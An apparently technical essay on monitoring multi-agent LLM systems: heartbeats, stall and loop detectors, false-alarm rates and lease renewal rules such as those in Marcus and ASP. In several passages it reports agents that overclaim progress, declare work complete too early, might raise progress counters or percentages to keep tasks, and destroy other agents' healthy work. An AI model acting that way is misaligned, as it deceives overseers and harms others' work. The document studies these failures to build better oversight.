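The figures also use different denominators. The 80.4% in OverclaimBench is a share of incomplete runs, and it falls to 54.6% as a share of all runs. That is still well above the 37.24% in real sessions, as expected, since every job in the benchmark is long and tedious while many real requests are short. The low mid-task scores on τ²-bench mostly reflect agents that had done more than they reported, which is the opposite of overclaiming.

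Nearly all of this evidence concerns single agents. The τ²-bench and StageIF results come from one agent at a time, and no second agent took part even in the test that assigned the remaining step to another system. The SWE-chat figures describe agents that report to a developer, and Yang and colleagues leave handoffs between agents to future work. The only controlled test of delegation compares requiring subagents with forbidding them, and it covers a single short-lived arrangement in which one agent starts the others and reports for all of them.

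It is still reasonable to apply the single-agent results to workers that report to a coordinator, since the same models write the reports. The checking methods are harder to carry over. OverclaimBench needed the subagents' complete reading logs, and FaithDetector needs the records from before the report. A coordinator usually gets back only a condensed summary, so it has nothing to compare the summary with unless the system gives it access to each worker's records.

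## Detecting an agent that is running but stalled

A worker's report on its own progress is weak evidence, so a coordinator needs other ways to notice that work has stopped. The simplest is the heartbeat timeout.

### What a heartbeat timeout detects

A timeout catches a crashed process, a machine without power or a broken network link, but it can't distinguish these from a slow process. Chandra and Toueg started from this difficulty in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), assuming a system with no upper limit on how long a message or a computing step can take. In such a system, even an hour of silence doesn't prove that a process is dead, because its next message may still be on its way.

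They therefore allowed failure detectors to make mistakes, and described them by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes. Accuracy limits how often it suspects processes that haven't crashed. In the timeout scheme they outline, a monitor that hears from a process it suspects withdraws the suspicion and lengthens that process's timeout. In their algorithms, a wrong suspicion can delay a decision but never make it wrong. A coordinator of LLM agents needs the same protection, because it will sometimes suspect a worker that is only slow.

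A fixed timeout gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas an accrual detector gives a number that grows as the silence lasts. The best-known version, which Hayashibara and colleagues introduced in 2004, records the intervals between recent heartbeats. From these it estimates $P_{\text{later}}(t)$, the probability that a healthy process would send its next heartbeat more than $t$ seconds after the last one. The level of suspicion is

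$$\varphi(t) = -\log_{10} P_{\text{later}}(t)$$

A healthy process would be silent for this long one time in ten at level 1 and one time in a thousand at level 3. Suppose the intervals are normally distributed with a mean of 30 seconds. After 39 seconds of silence, the level is 2.9 if the standard deviation is 3 seconds but only 0.7 if it is 10 seconds. The coordinator can, for instance, withhold new tasks at level 1 and restart the worker only at level 5.

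All of these detectors check for crashes, so even a perfect one would not flag the blocked worker in the 12-file example.

### Gray failure

The same problem is familiar in cloud computing. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud to define a condition in which at least one user of a system finds it unhealthy while the system's own monitor shows it as healthy. In one of the paper's examples, a server's request-handling module is stuck while its heartbeat module still works, which is almost the same failure as the blocked worker.

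In one type of incident, virtual machines had severe trouble reaching the network, for instance because of a driver bug. The manager that should have started a repair kept receiving their heartbeats, because a program on the same physical host collected them locally and passed them on. The heartbeats never crossed the broken part of the network, so no repair began until a customer reported the problem.

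In another incident, a storage server was short of capacity, but a reporting bug prevented the storage manager from detecting this, so it kept sending the server data until the server crashed. After a reboot the server looked healthy again, so the manager sent more data and it crashed again. The monitor detected each crash but not the capacity shortage that caused it. The system eventually took the server out of service, which put more pressure on the remaining servers and led to a cascading failure.

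The paper recommends monitoring several signs of health instead of a heartbeat alone, and probing a system roughly as its users would use it, though probes add load to a system that may already be struggling. It also recommends combining observations from many components, since each has information about only part of the system. Huang later presented Panorama, which analyses a system's code and turns its components into observers that can report the failures they encounter.

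In a team of agents, the "user" is whoever needs the worker's output. An agent waiting for file 4 can tell that the file hasn't arrived, even if the coordinator sees the worker's heartbeat every 30 seconds.

### The Agent Status Protocol's progress counter

The ASP draft, a version 0.1 proposal that Gosmar and colleagues published in October 2026, applies some of these ideas to agents. No standards body has reviewed or endorsed it. Everything it adds beyond the heartbeat timeout is optional, and the draft includes no measurements of how many stalls it would catch.

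An agent registers with a status server, which can be part of the coordinator, and declares a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds. Any message from the agent counts as a heartbeat, but messages about it from others do not. The server marks the agent as "unreachable" after 2.5 intervals without a heartbeat, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay. The agent's next message clears the "unreachable" mark. Until then, the server should keep the agent's last known task visible but mark it as stale.

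To make stalls detectable, the agent also declares `stallAfterSec`, a time limit in seconds. Each of its heartbeats must then carry `progressSeq`, a counter that the agent raises whenever it completes a step such as a model call, a tool call or a message. If the agent has at least one task in the state "working" or "retrying" and the counter hasn't risen for `stallAfterSec` seconds, the server sets the agent's health to "stalled" and notifies everyone who is watching. Only the server can assign this state, which ends with the first heartbeat that carries a higher `progressSeq`.

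When an agent starts work on a task, it can declare a maximum duration, `maxDurationSec`. If the task is still open when that time is up, the server may set it to "timed-out".

Other components can also report on the agent. A supervisor, a component that runs the agent's process, can report that it has crashed, and this overrides the agent's last report about itself until the agent sends a new message. A peer's report doesn't change the agent's health state. If a peer's calls to the agent keep timing out, the server records this and shows it next to the agent's own report that it is healthy. The draft leaves open whether several peers who agree should be able to change the health state. Some restriction seems wise, because otherwise a single mistaken or hostile agent could have other agents marked as broken.

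### The 12 files under a 300-second limit

Suppose the file-converting worker declares a `stallAfterSec` of 300. Its counter last rises at about minute 18, when file 3 passes its test, and then the main loop blocks. Heartbeats keep arriving with the same count, so at about minute 23 the server marks the worker as stalled. This is ten minutes before the missing fourth file would look suspicious on its own. The counter gives an earlier warning because a healthy worker raises it several times per file.

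The limit has to be longer than the longest healthy step. If one of the tests took seven minutes to run, the server would mark a healthy worker as stalled for the last two minutes. Gosmar and colleagues therefore recommend setting limits for each agent and, where useful, for each type of task.

They also recommend sending heartbeats from the main loop instead of a separate thread. The blocked worker would have stopped sending heartbeats at minute 18, and the server would have marked it unreachable 75 seconds later. But a healthy worker would also appear unreachable if it spent more than 12.5 minutes in a single call, even at the longest permitted interval.

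If the worker instead loops, making and undoing the same edit to file 4, every model call and tool call still raises the counter. At one step every 20 seconds, the counter rises 162 times between minute 18 and minute 72, while the number of converted files stays at three. The server never marks this worker as stalled. A limit below 20 seconds would flag it, but would also flag every healthy worker that takes steps at the same pace.

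The table shows what the server does in this and other cases, assuming that the worker also declared a maximum duration of two hours.

| What the worker does after minute 18 | Heartbeats | Counter | Server's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Stop | None arrives | "Unreachable" at about minute 19 |
| Blocks, with a separate heartbeat thread | Continue | Frozen | "Stalled" at about minute 23 |
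| Loops through model and tool calls | Continue | Rises | None until minute 120 |
| Declares that it is waiting for another agent | Continue | Frozen | None until minute 120 |
| Forgets the files and works on another task | Continue | Rises | None until minute 120 |

The result in the last row occurs because each agent has one counter for all its tasks. A step on any task raises it, so the counter can keep rising while the agent neglects every task but one. A separate counter for each task would fix this, but the looping worker would still go undetected.

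The worker also raises the counter itself, and nothing in ASP checks that a step took place. A stalled worker would pass the test if a bug raised the counter on each iteration of an idle loop, or if the worker raised it on purpose. The worker also declares its own limits, though a coordinator can set them in the deployment's configuration instead. Even then, the count remains an unverified signal of progress.

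An agent's internal measure of progress can be wrong without any intent to mislead. *Stuck in Place* (2026) studied simulated agents that push a block towards a goal and plan with a learned model of their surroundings (not a language model). In four of the test settings, at least 97% of the failures were stalls in which the block hardly moved. During these stalls, the agent's model predicted progress from each batch of actions, but actual progress was zero.

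### Workers that are waiting

ASP exempts waiting tasks from its stall alarm, but the worker itself declares that a task is waiting. An agent that always has an excuse, like the stalling one in the scheduling experiment by Chugh and colleagues, could stay in the waiting state without triggering the alarm.

The coordinator can check with the party the worker is supposedly waiting for. If that party has no open request from the worker, either the wait is unfounded or the request got lost, and the coordinator should act in both cases. An ASP heartbeat can carry the code "waiting-peer", but no standard field identifies the peer, so a coordinator would have to add one to make this check. With that field, it could also detect a deadlock by following the waits from agent to agent until they lead back to the first.

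Waits can also have their own time limits. ASP's maximum duration partly covers this, because it applies to any task that is still open, including one that is waiting. But a two-hour limit may be reasonable for converting 12 files and far too long for an approval that normally takes five minutes.

Some systems deliberately use heartbeats that don't report progress. *HPC-vQPU* (Liu, Elahi and Varetto, 2026) describes a service that simulates quantum processors on a supercomputer at the Pawsey centre in Australia. A conventional program on the supercomputer claims tasks from an outside server, submits them to the job queue and sends heartbeats for the tasks it holds. The paper calls this heartbeat "intentionally weak" because it does not prove fine-grained progress, only that the program is running and still keeping track of its tasks. If the heartbeats stop for longer than a set window, an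 operator can put the task back in the queue or mark it as failed.

This choice suits that system because a job may wait in the queue for hours through no fault of the program that submitted it, so a lack of progress would be weak evidence of a fault in the program. A separate message reports that the scheduler has accepted the job, which lets an operator distinguish a task that has only been claimed from one that has reached the supercomputer. However, if a simulation hung while the program that claimed it kept sending heartbeats, the task would remain "running". The recovery experiment doesn't cover this case, since it tested tasks whose agent had failed.

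### Detecting repeated actions

A step counter doesn't detect a looping worker, but the coordinator can read the record of the worker's actions without relying on the worker's own account. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) annotated 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, partly using AI tools. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the run if anyone had used it.

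The simplest test checks for identical tool calls. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool call's name and arguments and compares it with the hashes of the last 20 calls. The test detects a loop within three repetitions. The agent's developers added it because agents kept trying to read files that didn't exist, and step limits were too coarse to catch this.

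In the 12-file example, this test can mistake a healthy worker for a stalled one. A worker that needs several attempts at a file runs the same test command after each edit, so its calls are identical even though its code is changing. *DeLoop* (2026) avoids this by counting a step as a repeat only if the result also matches. In one of its examples, an agent counting clusters of servers asked three times for an unvisited server and received the same coordinates each time, because it never marked that server as visited. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses similar rules for coding agents and also checks whether an agent rereads the same material without making an edit in between. The rules need no model calls, so they take almost no compute.

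An agent that keeps getting the same result is not necessarily stalled. A worker checking on a slow build will receive "still running" several times in a row, and it is right to keep checking. *TIDE* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, treats a first return to an earlier state as possible exploration and counts a loop only if the agent immediately repeats the same cycle.

A worker can also unintentionally defeat all of these tests by rewording a search or changing a comment in each attempt. For such cases, the coordinator can check the worker's output instead of its actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests an alarm when the agent's state hasn't changed for a set number of steps. For the file-converting worker, the state could be the contents of its working directory. Comparing each state only with the previous one would miss a worker that makes and then undoes an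 edit, so the comparison has to go back further. Random changes to the files would still look like activity, which is a reason to count files that pass their tests instead.

A model can also repeat the same passage over and over within a single call. The step counter doesn't advance during the call, so ASP would flag the worker if the call lasted long enough. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) detects these loops from the text alone, by looking for a short sequence repeated at least three times at the end or for four identical lines in a row. A person checked 81 outputs and found that 88% of the detector's alarms were correct and that it caught 82% of the loops.

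### How often the alarms are wrong

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how closely repeated actions track failure. The researchers tested Jev, a fast model that picks an action from a list without writing out its reasoning, in text-based games with a limit of 100 actions. One game, MapReader, involves navigating a map and retrieving things. In 64 of 100 MapReader tasks, Jev took the same action in the same observed state at least three times. It solved only three of those tasks and all of the other 36. An alarm triggered the third time Jev took the same action in the same state would therefore have caught every failed run and wrongly flagged three of the 39 successful ones, or about 8%.

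This result is much better than MAST's step repetition category would suggest, since step repetition was also common in successful traces. The stricter definition probably explains part of the difference. The game probably matters too, because a stuck agent is more likely to repeat itself exactly if it chooses from a short list of actions than if it writes its own commands.

Yu and colleagues used the alarm to hand control to an LLM for up to two actions. On 60 further tasks, the combination solved 53 when the LLM took over before the second or the third identical action, and 47 when it took over before the fourth. With only 20 tasks per game, this is weak evidence that waiting longer does harm. Stall detectors can also raise false alarms, as a robot's detector in *WayFinder* (2026) sometimes did while the robot was going around a large obstacle. Measuring progress over a longer period reduces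 such false alarms but delays detection of real stalls.

The games also show that a lack of repetition is poor evidence of progress. When the experimenters simply blocked repeated actions on MapReader, the number of repeated actions beyond the threshold fell from 5,462 to about 40, but Jev still solved only 62 of 100 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stepping in, the pair solved 97 tasks despite 282 such repetitions. If a coordinator penalises repetition, workers may stop repeating themselves without making any more progress.

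The most direct measurement in a system with several LLM agents comes from George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*. They built a stock-market assistant with a supervisor and two specialist agents, and recorded 1,575 runs. In 57 of these, the agents either hit a limit on repeated steps or kept regenerating information they already had. The table shows how well four tests identified these 57 runs.

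| Test | Bad runs caught | Healthy runs flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually frequent calls | 44% | 35% | 5% |
| Repeated sequences of calls | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| Similar outputs | 91% | 18% | 16% |
| Repeated sequences, confirmed by similar outputs | 86% | 2% | 62% |

Frequency alone was almost useless, because healthy runs also call the same tools many times. Comparing outputs failed because the test measures text similarity, and long tables of daily share prices look alike even when they belong to different companies. Requiring both signs removed most of the false alarms and caused few additional missed loops. These figures are all probably optimistic, because George and colleagues chose the best thresholds using the same runs on which they report results.

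Detectors that learn what normal behaviour looks like can also flag many healthy runs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) trained a monitor only on healthy runs, using features such as the text of each step, the tool called and the time taken. The monitor caught between 48% and 100% of planted loops, depending on the collection of runs. It flagged 17% of healthy runs in one comparison and 36% in another. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another with matched tasks and tools, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and performed no better than chance. This suggests that a team has to recalibrate such a monitor when it changes its workers' model. These false alarm rates cover every kind of failure the monitor looks for, not only loops.

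Even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if stalls are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that stall, $r$ the share of stalls that the detector catches and $f$ the share of healthy runs that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is then

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes this calculation for a general failure detector that catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of healthy runs. If 5% of runs fail, 25% of its alarms are correct, but if 1% of runs fail, only 6% of its alarms are correct. The best test in the table above had $r$ at 86% and $f$ at about 2%. With 3.6% of runs bad, 62% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% were bad, about 30% would be.

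An alarm of this quality justifies a low-effort response, such as a closer look or a message to the worker, before the coordinator considers revocation. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for processing DNA sequencing data. When the agent repeats a tool call, the model is told to stop and summarise. This happened 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached its call limit.

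Such caps end many runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, in one part of its data, the software around the agents, rather than an agent, terminated nearly half of the failed runs. Developers can check for missing caps before running the agents. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches an agent's code for paths that could repeat model calls, tool calls or handoffs without an effective limit, and applied it to 6,549 projects. A step cap stops a looping worker but not a blocked one, which takes no further steps, so a coordinator also needs a time limit.

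## Claims that expire, and what should renew them

Detecting a stall doesn't free the task, because the worker still holds its claim. A lease can end the claim automatically, but only if nothing renews it. Whether an idle worker can keep a task therefore depends on what the coordinator accepts as a renewal.

### The original lease

Leases come from research on file systems. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, wanted workstations to keep local copies of a server's files without ever using an outdated copy. They define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. In their design, the server needs a workstation's approval to change a file while that workstation's lease on it is running.

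Suppose a workstation runs a program from the server and receives a ten-second lease on it. If it runs the program again five seconds later, it can use its local copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds it has to renew the lease with the server, and it gets the new version if the file has changed. If someone installs a new version while the lease is running, the server needs approval from every leaseholder. A workstation that has crashed can't reply, so the server waits for that lease to expire before making the change. The crash delays the change by at most ten seconds, whereas an ordinary lock would stay in place until somebody removed it.

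The server and the holder don't need to communicate for the lease to end, but their clocks have to be good enough. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may treat the lease as over while the holder still relies on it. The opposite errors only cause extra messages. The clocks don't have to show the same time, as long as there is a known limit to how far they drift, because the server can send the term as a duration. The holder also has to allow for delay. If the server grants a term $t_s$, the message takes $m$ to arrive and be processed, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowance for clock error, the holder can rely on the lease for

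$$t_c = \max(0,\; t_s - m - \varepsilon)$$

A second or two makes no difference to a 15-minute claim on a task, but it could use up most of a three-second lease.

In Gray and Cheriton's data, a ten-second lease removed 90% of the traffic needed to keep unshared files consistent, and longer leases gained little more. They could choose such a short term because a workstation that loses its lease only has to send another message. Terms suited to file caches are a poor guide for tasks, because an agent that loses its claim may lose an hour of work when another agent starts the task over.

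They also noticed an early form of the heartbeat problem. In their main analysis, a workstation extends a lease only when it next needs the file, so leases on unused files run out. It could instead renew ahead of time to avoid waiting, but then an idle workstation would keep extending leases on files it wasn't using.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that an expired lease only permits the coordinator to give the work to someone else. It doesn't show that the holder is dead. A worker that the operating system paused for lack of memory may resume after its lease expires and continue as if it still held the task, so the coordinator also needs a way to reject its late writes.

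### Cursor's agents and their locks

Cursor tried to coordinate agents with locks before settling on a different design. It describes this work in two posts on its site, which give figures but no published data. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes coding agents with equal roles that coordinated through a shared file. Each agent looked up what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from taking the same task.

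Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to acquire a lock they already had, and others changed the file without acquiring the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. In a longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin puts the figure at one to three and adds that more prompting didn't help. Cursor also gave the agents a tool for explicitly waiting on another agent's work, but they rarely used it.

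An expiry time would have freed locks held by agents that had failed or forgotten to release them. It probably wouldn't have restored most of the throughput, because every agent needed the same file and had to queue for it even when the others released the lock promptly.

Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but an agent's write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This solved the problem of stuck locks, and Lin describes the system as simpler and more robust. But the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work went on for long periods without progress.

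In the next design, a planner set out the work, an executor was responsible for completing it and started workers for individual tasks, and a judge decided after each round whether another was needed. This resolved many of the coordination problems, but each round was only as fast as its slowest worker. Cursor then merged planning into the executor and dropped the judge. The executor, which now had to plan, supervise, review and merge, sometimes stopped running agents or claimed the work was complete before it was.

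In the final design, planners create tasks and can hand parts of their area to subplanners. Each worker has its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it writes a single handoff, which the system passes to the planner. Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour. Not every commit is verified work, because Cursor deliberately accepted a small, steady rate of errors. Requiring every commit to be fully correct had slowed the system down.

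Agents in this design no longer manage locks on a shared file, which they did badly, but a worker can still hold a task for too long. According to the first post, agents "occasionally run for far too long" even after being divided into planners and workers, so clear roles don't remove the need for a time limit.

### What each kind of renewal proves

Many systems renew a claim when they receive a heartbeat. In the issue tracker Beads, the holder of an issue keeps its lease by sending a heartbeat before the lease expires. According to Beads' *bd heartbeat*, this rule is for workers that stop because they died. The software library Cyclium starts a separate process that renews the claim three times per lease period. This process ends if the process doing the task crashes, so a renewal shows only that the task's process still exists.

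A coordinator can instead renew a claim whenever the agent sends a message as part of its work, such as a tool call. If the system has no automatic heartbeats, this is better evidence, because an agent whose main loop has blocked will stop sending messages. But an agent that repeats the same call forever will keep its claim. A step counter like the one Gosmar and colleagues propose has the same weakness.

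A progress report proves only that the worker wrote a report, though it seems closer to the work. A coordinator that renews a claim on every report doesn't even require the reported percentage to rise. Even if it did, an agent could raise the number without finishing anything, as the false reports in real coding sessions suggest.

Renewing only on a newly verified work unit ties the claim to output. How much the renewal proves then depends on the test.

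Nomad, HashiCorp's tool for running software on groups of machines, is a precedent outside agent systems. It sets a progress deadline when it rolls out a new version of a program. According to HashiCorp's *Building Resilient Infrastructure with Nomad*, the deadline restarts each time another copy of the program becomes healthy. If no copy does so in time, Nomad marks the rollout as failed. The default deadline is ten minutes.

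The table applies the four rules, each with a 15-minute lease, to the worker that has to convert 12 files. The blocked and looping workers both stop making progress at minute 18, after the third file.

| What renews the claim | Blocked worker | Looping worker | Healthy worker on a file that takes 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat from a separate thread | Keeps the task | Keeps the task | Keeps the task |
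| Tool call or other message from the main loop | Loses it at about minute 33 | Keeps the task | Keeps the task if it sends a message in time |
| Progress report | Loses it 15 minutes after its last report | Keeps the task if it goes on reporting | Keeps the task if it reports in time |
| Newly verified file | Loses it at minute 33 | Loses it at minute 33 | Loses it after 15 minutes |

Only the last rule catches the looping worker, but it is also the only one that takes the task away from a healthy worker in regular contact.

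### How Marcus renews its leases

Marcus is an open-source coordinator for coding agents. Each agent works on its own branch of a project, and a board shows which agent holds each task. *Resilience and Task Recovery System*, a Marcus design document, sets the goal of detecting dead agents within seconds or minutes without taking tasks from slow ones. Marcus extends an agent's lease on its task whenever the agent calls one of Marcus's tools, for example to record a decision or ask for information about the task. The developers chose this approach over heartbeats.

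The document argues that stuck or dead agents stop making such calls. This is true of dead and blocked agents, but a looping agent may well ask for the same information repeatedly. The rule also misses work that doesn't involve Marcus, since an agent can edit files and run tests on its own machine for several minutes without calling any of Marcus's tools.

The length of each renewal depends on how far the agent says it has got. Marcus' *Source code for src.core.assignment_lease* contains the current values.

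| What the agent has reported | Lease | Grace period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 180 seconds | 60 seconds | 240 seconds |
| A first report, or less than 25% | 240 seconds | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| From 25% to just under 75%, after the first report | 300 seconds | 60 seconds | 360 seconds |
| At least 75%, after the first report | 360 seconds | 90 seconds | 450 seconds |

The grace period is extra time after a lease expires. A monitor checks once a minute for leases whose grace period has also ended. In the code, it takes a task away only if the agent has been silent for more than five times the median interval between its updates, by default. An agent that normally makes contact every minute can therefore lose its task after about six minutes of silence in the middle of the job, once its lease and grace period are over. One that normally makes contact every four minutes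 has 20 minutes.

In the 12-file example, suppose the worker makes contact once a minute until it blocks at minute 18, having reported 25%. Its lease ends at minute 23 and the grace period at minute 24, so the monitor frees the task by about minute 25. If the worker instead loops and reports "25%, still on file 4" every minute, Marcus never frees the task. A healthy worker that made contact only when it finished a file would lose the task before its first file was due at minute 6.

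Marcus's developers encountered this last problem. According to comments in the code, they lengthened most of the time limits on 12 April 2026 because agents often went more than two minutes without reporting while they wrote code. The old limits had expired during this work, and Marcus had reassigned the tasks. The developers had also assumed that a nearly finished task needed a shorter lease, but the final tests, builds and merges produced gaps of 161 to 215 seconds between reports, which often exceeded the 210-second limit. On 25 April they gave the final phase the longest lease instead of the shortest.

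These comments come from one project's experiments and don't include the share of tasks affected, but they show how much work a false expiry can waste. In one run, an agent reported 25% progress and then 50%, but Marcus discarded the second report because it arrived after the agent's lease had expired. The next agent started from scratch and wrote 341 lines of duplicate source code and 506 lines of duplicate tests. Marcus now keeps the information from a late report but still doesn't renew the expired lease.

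The percentage an agent reports affects only how long each renewal lasts, and falsely reporting 80% instead of 30% gains the agent 90 seconds per renewal. An older guide, Marcus' *What Happens When an Agent Reports Task Progress*, describes leases that last hours. For a task estimated at 3.2 hours, reporting 75% produced a lease of 1.04 hours, and reporting 50% would have produced one of 1.6 hours, so understating progress gained time. But the larger problem in both designs is that any report renews the lease.

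Neither of Marcus' two apparent safeguards against endless renewal stops it in the default mode. The specification, *Assignment Lease System*, describes `max_renewals`, set to ten, as a safety cap. In the code, the tenth renewal only logs a warning, and the lease continues. Extensions through tool calls don't count towards the ten.

The other safeguard shortens each renewal by 10% to discourage agents from renewing forever. If the first lease lasts $T$ and nothing else affects the later ones, the longest possible hold would be

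$$T + 0.9\,T + 0.9^2\,T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-0.9} = 10\,T$$

This doesn't limit the total lease time, because Marcus also sets a minimum lease length. Once renewals shrink to that minimum, they stay there, and the total can grow indefinitely. The code that runs by default, with leases of a few minutes, doesn't shrink renewals at all.

Marcus does enforce a limit on one kind of extension. In an earlier run, an agent's lease expired while it was resolving a merge conflict between its changes and somebody else's, and the work was lost. The monitor now inspects the agent's files before taking away a task. If it finds an unresolved conflict, it adds five minutes, up to twice per lease. The agent doesn't have to ask for the extra time and can't get it just by claiming a conflict.

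The merge conflict is evidence of a reason for delay, but it doesn't prove that anyone is working on it. An agent that crashed in the middle of a merge leaves the same conflict behind and also gets the ten extra minutes. Because of the limit, such a mistake can add at most ten minutes.

### Leases that never expire

A lease also has to be implemented correctly. In May 2026, Electric, an open-source project that includes a server for agents, fixed a bug in which the first heartbeat deleted a claim's expiry time. The function that recorded heartbeats could also accept a new expiry time, and when it received none, it overwrote the existing one with an empty value. Later heartbeats didn't restore it.

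A search for expired claims doesn't find a claim that has no expiry time. Most users wouldn't have noticed the bug, because a worker that finished normally still released its claim. It mattered only when something prevented the release, which is the case the lease was meant to handle. The same set of fixes addressed one such failure, in which restarting Electric's server could lose the in-memory token needed to release certain claims, leaving them marked as active. Without expiry times, nothing would have ended those claims automatically.

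After the fix, a heartbeat updates only the record of when the worker was last heard from. Code that needs to extend a lease must do so explicitly. This separates liveness from the right to hold a task, so a developer recording that a worker is alive can no longer extend or destroy a claim by accident.

Netresearch's *ADR-104* (2026), a design record for a queue of runs, describes another system that recorded leases but never renewed them or acted on their expiry. When a worker died, its run stayed marked as running and no other worker could take it. A test that checks only whether a claim has an expiry time would have missed this. A better test kills a worker mid-task and checks that another worker gets the task, then repeats the check with a worker that blocks but keeps sending heartbeats.

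### The cost of renewing only on verified files

If workers hold tasks on 15-minute leases that they can renew only by converting another file, the coordinator frees the blocked worker's task at minute 33. Healthy workers can also lose their tasks, because 5% of files take longer than 15 minutes even when nothing is wrong.

Let $q$ be the share of healthy files that take longer than the lease and $n$ the number of files. If the files' times are independent, the worker gets through the whole job without losing its claim with probability $(1-q)^n$. The share of healthy jobs that lose the claim at least once is therefore

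$$1-(1-q)^n = 1-0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

Nearly half of all healthy workers lose their task under a lease that looks generous for one file. If only 1% of files take longer than the lease, 11% of healthy workers still lose their task. To lower that to 5%, the coordinator needs a lease long enough that only about 0.43% of files, or one in 235, exceed it.

Assuming that slow files occur independently is a strong assumption. If they tend to occur together, perhaps because one machine is overloaded, fewer jobs are affected. In the extreme case where either all 12 files are slow or none is, only 5% of healthy jobs lose their claim. If slow files never occurred together, the figure would be 60%. Instead of relying on the formula, a team can use its own records to measure the share of whole jobs that a proposed lease would have interrupted.

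A longer lease interrupts fewer healthy workers but leaves a stalled task idle for longer. Let $L$ be the length of the lease in minutes, $s$ the share of jobs whose worker stalls, and $F$ the time lost when a healthy worker loses its claim, including what the next worker needs to understand the task and repeat unfinished work. If stalls begin just after a verified file, as in the example, the expected loss per job is roughly

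$$s\,L + (1-s)\,F\left[1-(1-q(L))^n\right]$$

where $q(L)$ is the share of healthy files that take longer than $L$. The first term grows with the lease and the second shrinks. (The formula counts only the first time a healthy job loses its claim.)

Suppose 1% of healthy files take longer than 25 minutes and a false expiry wastes 20 minutes. Extending the lease from 15 to 25 minutes saves healthy jobs an average of 6.9 minutes but delays recovery of each stalled job by ten minutes. The longer lease is better unless more than 41% of jobs stall. If a false expiry wastes only five minutes, because the next worker can pick up where the last one stopped, the shorter lease is better once 15% of jobs stall. How quickly a coordinator should take back tasks therefore depends heavily on how much time is lost when another worker takes over.

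This counts an idle minute and a wasted minute as equally bad. If five other agents are waiting for the files, each idle minute does more harm, which favors a shorter lease.

Smaller work units also shorten the wait, because a healthy worker finishes each one sooner and the lease can be shorter. But each job then has more units, and any of them can cause a false expiry. To interrupt no more than 5% of healthy jobs with 24 units instead of 12, the coordinator would need a lease that only about 0.21% of healthy units exceed.

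The right lease length may also vary between files. Gray and Cheriton suggest that a server could set the term separately for each file and workstation, based on how they behave. A coordinator could similarly base each file's lease on how long earlier files of similar size and type took to convert.

### When the holder is still alive

Experiments in *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) show what can happen when claims expire based only on time. The paper studies agents that have enough permissions on a computer to harm each other's work. For example, an agent that needs a network port may shut down the healthy program using it. LeaseGuard records who is using each resource and checks whether the holder is healthy before it allows a destructive action.

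A test of LeaseGuard used two small language models and 60 invented conflicts. When the prompt only asked the agents to preserve existing work, they destroyed a healthy task in 73.3% of cases. With LeaseGuard, they never destroyed one, and in 91.7% of cases the new task also succeeded without harming the old one. A lock that made agents take turns but recorded no owner was no better than no protection, because an agent could wait for its turn and then still shut down the same program.

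But the protection ended with the lease. In a separate test, a healthy holder missed a renewal, and LeaseGuard then let another agent displace it. This was one constructed case, so it doesn't show how often that would happen. But the result follows directly from the rule, and any coordinator that treats an expired lease as proof that its holder has failed would do the same.

Zhu and colleagues recommend more reliable renewals, a grace period that takes the holder's health into account, or a trusted supervisor that can confirm whether the holder is alive. For idle workers, a health check has to look for signs of work on the claimed task. If it only confirms that the process is running, it lets a blocked worker keep its claim as well as a slow one, and the coordinator is back to renewing on heartbeats.

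Renewing a claim also requires identifying the worker reliably. An early version of LeaseGuard accepted an action if it carried the holder's task number, so another agent could impersonate the holder by copying the number. The later version also checks which account sent the request. Claim renewals need the same check, or one agent could renew another's lease.

### Caps, deadlines and extensions

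Renewing a claim only on verified units also limits the total time a worker can hold a task. A worker with 12 files and a 15-minute lease can hold the task for at most 180 minutes, since each file can renew the claim only once. This limit is loose, because a healthy worker needs about 72 minutes. A worker that delivered one file every 14 minutes would never lose its claim, although it would take more than twice as long as it should.

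The other rules have no such limit, so the coordinator has to add one. It could cap the number of renewals, as Whizbang's *Work Pump*, part of a library for processing queued work, does. But a cap on renewals is a deadline that arrives sooner for workers that renew more often. Suppose the coordinator allows ten renewals of a two-minute lease, and a heartbeat renews the lease every 30 seconds. The tenth renewal comes at minute 5 and the claim ends at minute 7, long before a healthy worker could convert the 12 files. The worker would need 140 renewals to keep its claim until minute 72.

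Enforcing Marcus's limit of ten renewals would have a similar effect. According to its code comments, agents report progress about once a minute on average, so many would use up their renewals in about ten minutes. They could double that time by reporting half as often, so a cap of this kind penalises agents for keeping the coordinator informed.

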